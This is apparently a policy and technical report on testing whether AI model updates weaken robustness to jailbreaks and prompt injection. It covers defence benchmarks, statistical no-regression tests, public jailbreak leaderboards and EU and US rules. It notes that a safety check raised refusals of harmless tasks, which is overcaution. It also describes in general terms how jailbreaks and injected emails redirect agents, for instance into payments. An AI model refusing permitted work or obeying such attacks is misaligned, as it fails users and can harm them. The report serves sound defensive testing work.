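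Most of these results come from one training run per model, so small changes mean little. In six further runs, Qwen2.5-7B completed an average of 92 percent of ordinary tasks, which suggests that its apparent fall to 84 percent was due to chance.

When Agarwal and colleagues included the safety check in training Qwen2.5-7B, the model's refusal rate rose from 59 to 87 percent on harmful tasks, but also from 7 to 15 percent on harmless ones.

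The balance between harmful requests stopped and harmless ones blocked depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 of every 10,000 requests to GPT-5 were harmful, then at the rates in the table it would block about 9 of them, along with about 2,400 harmless ones. Real users would see far fewer wrongful refusals, because each harmless task in this test is a close copy of a malicious one. GPT-5 completed 99 percent of the separate set of ordinary tasks.

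### Two defences compared

One defence is better outright than another if it is at least as good on both security and usefulness, and better on at least one. Dhouib and colleagues' results for Gemma include one case where this is true and one where it may not be.

| | RAISED | SecAlign++ |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
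| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed under attack | 55.5% | 46.2% |
| AgentDyn, attack success rate | 1.6% | 1.0% |

On AgentDojo, RAISED completes more tasks than SecAlign++, and its attack success rate is no higher.

On AgentDyn, RAISED completes many more tasks than SecAlign++ but appears to let slightly more attacks through. If those figures are right, the choice between them depends on how much harm a successful attack does and how often attacks occur. If 1 percent of tasks contained an attack, RAISED would complete about 14,350 more tasks per 100,000 and allow 6 more successful attacks. SecAlign++ would then be the better choice only if the harm from one successful attack outweighed the benefit of about 2,400 completed tasks. That is unlikely for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but quite possible for one that handles medical records. If every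 task contained an attack, the break-even figure would fall to about 16 tasks.

However, RAISED's attack success rate on AgentDyn varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so it may be as secure as SecAlign++. More testing could show that the apparent trade-off between robustness and capability is instead a clear advantage for one defence.

### The trade-off in tool use

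For tool use, the evidence mostly suggests that models can be made more robust without becoming less useful. Different methods reached similar security with very different losses of usefulness, which would not happen if each gain in robustness required a fixed loss. A provider whose function-calling update makes a model easier to redirect therefore can't simply claim that the feature required the weakness. One remaining drawback of robustness is computing time. SecPO took 18 hours on 16 specialised processors for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the team then reused the attacks it had found to train the 27-billion-parameter one in 7 hours on 8 processors.

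The strongest results call for caution because they come from open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and the teams that invented the defences ran the tests. GPT-5-Mini's small losses in chat also suggest that a commercial provider may not recover all the lost capability.

No one has shown that a model can be completely secure without losing much of its capability. An adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases against SecPO, while the designs that came closest to stopping every attack completed fewer than half of the tasks that undefended models did. A developer who needs a firm guarantee that a stranger's email can't trigger a payment still has to accept a less capable agent or ask users to confirm more of its actions.

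## What testing practice and law require of an update

Testers could check an update against any of the four standards, but a good no-regression test needs thousands of attack attempts. Two prominent public benchmarks of jailbreak resistance also leave out tools. Legal requirements are looser. In the EU, giving a model new tools can require a provider that follows the code of practice to redo its risk assessment before release. California and New York require a public report on any substantially modified model, but largely let providers decide which changes qualify. None of the three regimes requires a provider to show that an updated model is at least as robust as the old one.

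### Turning the standards into tests

| Standard | What the tester examines | The update passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Attack success rates of both versions | The new rate is reliably lower |
| No-regression | Attack success rates of both versions | Any increase is reliably smaller than an agreed margin |
| Stated-purpose | The new feature, the release notes and the old version's retirement date | The feature works, the notes give the side effects, and developers have time to avoid them |
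| Fixed-threshold | The new version's attack success rate, with its new tools connected | The rate is reliably below the threshold |

"Reliably" here means that the result holds across the whole 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the measurements reasonably well. Every test also needs a set of harmless requests.

A fixed threshold often requires the least testing because the old version doesn't have to be tested. If about 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. For a payment tool, a developer might want a threshold of 0.01 percent, which would take about 30,000 attempts, all failing, at the same confidence.

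Checking whether an update meets the stated-purpose standard mostly means reading documents. But a provider can only disclose side effects in its release notes if it has measured them, so it still has to compare the two versions.

### A no-regression test with an agreed margin

No finite test can show that an update hasn't raised the attack success rate at all. The provider and its customers therefore need to agree on a margin, the largest increase they would accept. Medical researchers set a similar margin when they test whether a cheaper drug works nearly as well as an established one. The test has four steps, illustrated here with a margin of one percentage point.

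1. Before any testing, the parties settle the margin, the attacks, the number of tries per request, the judge, and the model's settings and filters.
2. The tester runs the attacks on both versions.
3. The tester subtracts the old success rate from the new one and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference.
4. The update passes only if the top of that interval is below one point.

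Suppose 5 of 100 attacks succeed on the old version and 6 of 100 on the new one. The interval runs from about −5.3 to 7.3 points. The update doesn't pass because the true increase could be as large as 7 points. With 10,000 attempts per version and success rates of 5.0 and 5.2 percent, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 points, and the update passes.

Letting a provider report that it found "no significant difference", as it might prefer, would reward poor testing, because small tests often miss real increases. With 100 attempts per version, a real rise in the success rate from 5 to 6 percent would produce a significant result less than one time in ten.

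The number of attempts needed to detect a rise from p to q is roughly

attempts per version = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent two-sided significance level.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

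If the true rate is 5 percent, showing that an unchanged model is within a one-point margin takes about 7,460 attempts per version, almost as many as detecting a one-point rise.

The last row applies to the most robust models. Single attempts at the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 about 0.1 percent of the time. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks, so running each one once would probably not reveal that a successor was twice as easy to attack.

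These figures assume independent attempts. An automated attacker that makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios produces 8,000 results, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 8,000 results provide as much information as about 380 independent ones.

Running the same attacks on both versions can reduce the number of attacks needed to detect a change. Suppose 2 percent of attacks work only on the new version and 1 percent work only on the old one. The success rate has risen by one percentage point, and the tester could detect this with about 2,350 different attacks, each tried once on each version.

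Small increases can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the success rate by half a percentage point would double it from 5 to 10 percent, yet each could pass a test that allows a one-point increase. Testers can prevent this by comparing every new version with the same reference version instead of the one before it. Once the provider retires the reference version, only the provider can run that comparison, and only if it has kept the weights.

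A single margin for all attacks could hide a regression in one category of harm, like those Anthropic found in Claude Opus 5.5. Separate margins would reveal it, but each category needs its own sample. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent in each of ten categories would take about 81,500 attempts per version.

### Rerunning old attacks and developing new ones

A tester should rerun old attacks because real attackers will, and because retraining can undo a defence that used to work. But a new version can resist every old attack and still have new weaknesses, as Mitra found with Gemma 3.

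The tester needs to search for attacks on each version separately, using the same attacking model and the same budget. If old attacks fail on the new version but new ones succeed as often as the old ones did, the update has moved the model's weaknesses without reducing them. Using different attackers makes the comparison hard to interpret, as happened when Claude Fable 5.1 proved easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in a test with a newer attacking model.

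Timm and colleagues reworked published jailbreaks for their leaderboard because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks. They left out methods that adapt to the model under test because these would have cost too much to run at that scale. They note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks tend to plateau. A no-regression test that only replays fixed attacks will therefore become less informative as models improve.

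### What two public benchmarks count as passing

The AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 tests models against the minimum standard that Timm and colleagues propose for jailbreaks involving mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model gets a clean result if the testers find no universal jailbreak.

They tested 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques, 1,000 of them random and 500 chosen by an expert. They first tried each combination on 8 harmful requests in each area of risk, then tried those that worked on at least half on 24 more. They tested the combinations that passed this second stage on the full set of 72, where a combination had to work on about 54 to count as universal. A model could therefore pass even if one combination worked on 50 of the 72 requests in every area.

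The leaderboard also estimates that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume that the attacker has the team's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

A clean result is weaker evidence about rare jailbreaks. If the 1,000 random combinations are a fair sample and none is a universal jailbreak, up to 0.3 percent of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. Out of more than 100 million possible combinations, that could be 300,000. In a check against human labels, the automated judge also missed about 24 percent of real successes, while wrongly flagging only 2.3 percent of failures.

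*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers a wider range of harms, from hate speech to privacy violations. It puts 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then in jailbreak form, and reports the share of unsafe replies. It has no pass mark. Each model gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A grade of Excellent requires an unsafe share of at most 0.1 percent, and the other grades depend on

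relative score = model's share of unsafe replies / reference model's share of unsafe replies

A score between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a grade of Good. A buyer could make Good a minimum requirement, but the grades are too coarse for a no-regression test. If the reference model's unsafe share were 20 percent, an update could raise another model's share from 12 to 28 percent without changing its grade.

The judge's errors are another problem. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. At those error rates, the benchmark's measured rate of unsafe replies would be 37.9 percent even if every reply were safe. The measured rate under attack was only 18.65 percent, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies there, perhaps because the replies in the check were unusually hard to judge. Readers therefore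 can't use the published error rates to correct the results. MLCommons warns against treating the measured rates as precise, but considers the judge stable enough for relative grades.

Neither benchmark tests models that use tools. The leaderboard sends chat messages and scores the written replies, and MLCommons excludes tool-using systems from this edition. If the benchmarks had existed in June 2023, they could have detected a change in GPT-4's chat refusals, but they could not have shown whether function calling had made the model easier to redirect.

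### When an update gets a system card

A system card is a provider's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish one when they deploy a model and update it if they substantially modify the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on model reporting.

The documentation providers publish depends on the kind of change. OpenAI issued a separate safety card for its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. For the agent product dots, it only added an appendix to an existing card, and for its correction to image encoding, it only advised rerunning evaluations. Judging by these examples, a new version of a model gets fuller documentation than a change to the software around it, although both can affect robustness.

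GPT-4.1 was an exception. OpenAI released it through the API in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. When the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it published results from its standard safety evaluations and said that the model performed about as well on them as GPT-4o. So GPT-4.1 may have met the no-regression standard on those evaluations from the start, but developers who adopted it in April had no way to check.

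OpenAI's reason for omitting the card was also a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because a model can be less capable than a company's best and still be easy to redirect. GPT-4.1 accepted about a million tokens of input, far more than GPT-4o, so it had much more room for hostile text.

By contrast, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor before release, and shelved the new model in September 2026 after it did worse on alignment tests. But those tests did not involve an attacker, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would have stopped the launch over an equally large rise in jailbreaks. Two cases are also too few to establish that OpenAI's practice has changed, particularly since it did not regard GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

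Outsiders may also have less time to compare versions than they once did. OpenAI kept gpt-4-0314 available for about three years, but it will shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4.1 in January 2027, 21 months after the model's release.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security for models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary because providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

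A provider that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a material change in what the model can do, including through "access to additional tools". If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

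The code can therefore apply to a new tool feature even if the weights stay the same, but only if the change is material. Adding a weather lookup would hardly affect a judgment about cyberattack risk, whereas letting a model run programs and connect to other computers might. The code is also aimed at large-scale harm. OpenAI says its governance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An email assistant that leaks one user's correspondence doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

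The code comes closest to the fixed-threshold standard. Providers set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin, and must not release a model that fails the criteria. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The code sets no maximum attack success rate, so much depends on each provider's criteria.

It also contains elements of a no-regression test. The report must compare the risks, safeguards and evaluation scores of the different versions. Providers of the most capable models normally update their reports every six months, but can skip an update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. A model does not have to meet that standard to be released.

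CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But application developers may see little of the resulting evidence, because providers send the full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A system card can serve as the report.

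New York's RAISE Act uses the same words for modified models, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law specifies whether a new tool counts as a substantial modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a public framework the criteria they use to decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. A company could include new tools in those criteria or leave them out. The laws define an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", so a regulator could argue that adding a tool modifies the model even if its weights stay the same. Retraining a model to call functions would be a clearer case of modification than connecting an unchanged model to a search engine.

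If a new tool triggers a report, the report must cover basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers need not report whether attacks have become more successful. If an update raised the success rate of attacks on an email assistant from 5 to 6 percent, a developer could comply fully without mentioning it.

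| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Case for accepting systemic risks "materially undermined" | "Substantially modified version" | Same wording as California |
| What the provider must do | Reassess the risks and update its report to the AI Office | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
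| New tools | An example of a trigger, if the change is material | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American laws would have avoided the argument over whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model, because they base the duty to report on the amount of computing used in training, not on the company's own view of the model. OpenAI has not published that amount for GPT-4.1.

Developers can still disagree with critics over what their own frameworks require. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown that it could work autonomously over long periods, though the company lacked a definitive way to measure this. According to Fortune, Nathan Calvin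 of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of treating its criteria as ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. A vague definition of "substantially modified" could lead to a similar dispute over an update.

The laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours. But the definition covers events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so many small unauthorised payments after an update would probably not qualify.

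### Dividing the duties

The provider is in the best position to compare two versions of a model. If 1,000 application developers each ran the test for a rise from 5 to 6 percent, they would make about 16 million attempts, while the provider could learn the same thing with 16,300. The provider can also hold its filters constant during the test and keep the weights of retired versions. It should therefore run the general comparison, publish the results by category, and tell developers when it changes the model, filters or routing.

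The American laws also impose their duties on the companies that train models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only build applications on other companies' models, including through APIs, are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

But a provider can't test every application. Only the developer of a shopping assistant knows which payment function the model can call, what data it can read and how much money it can spend. The developer should test the finished application against a threshold before switching versions, limit the model's permissions, and put confirmation steps in its own code. If the provider's general comparison has shown no regression, a few hundred attacks on the application may be enough to find a serious problem with its tools.

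Developers need information from the provider to do this well. Under the EU code's separate transparency chapter, providers keep their model documentation up to date, retain it for ten years and share it with companies that build on the model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The European Commission's safety chapter also lists tools that help others reduce systemic risks as an example of a safeguard.

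People who use an application usually can't choose the model version or test it themselves, but they can decide which accounts to connect, read a confirmation request before approving it, and report suspicious actions. The EU code requires signatories to help users and application developers report serious incidents, including by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Users can reasonably be expected not to approve an unfamiliar payment, but an application that asks for approval at every step will teach them to click without reading, so developers should save these requests for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files.
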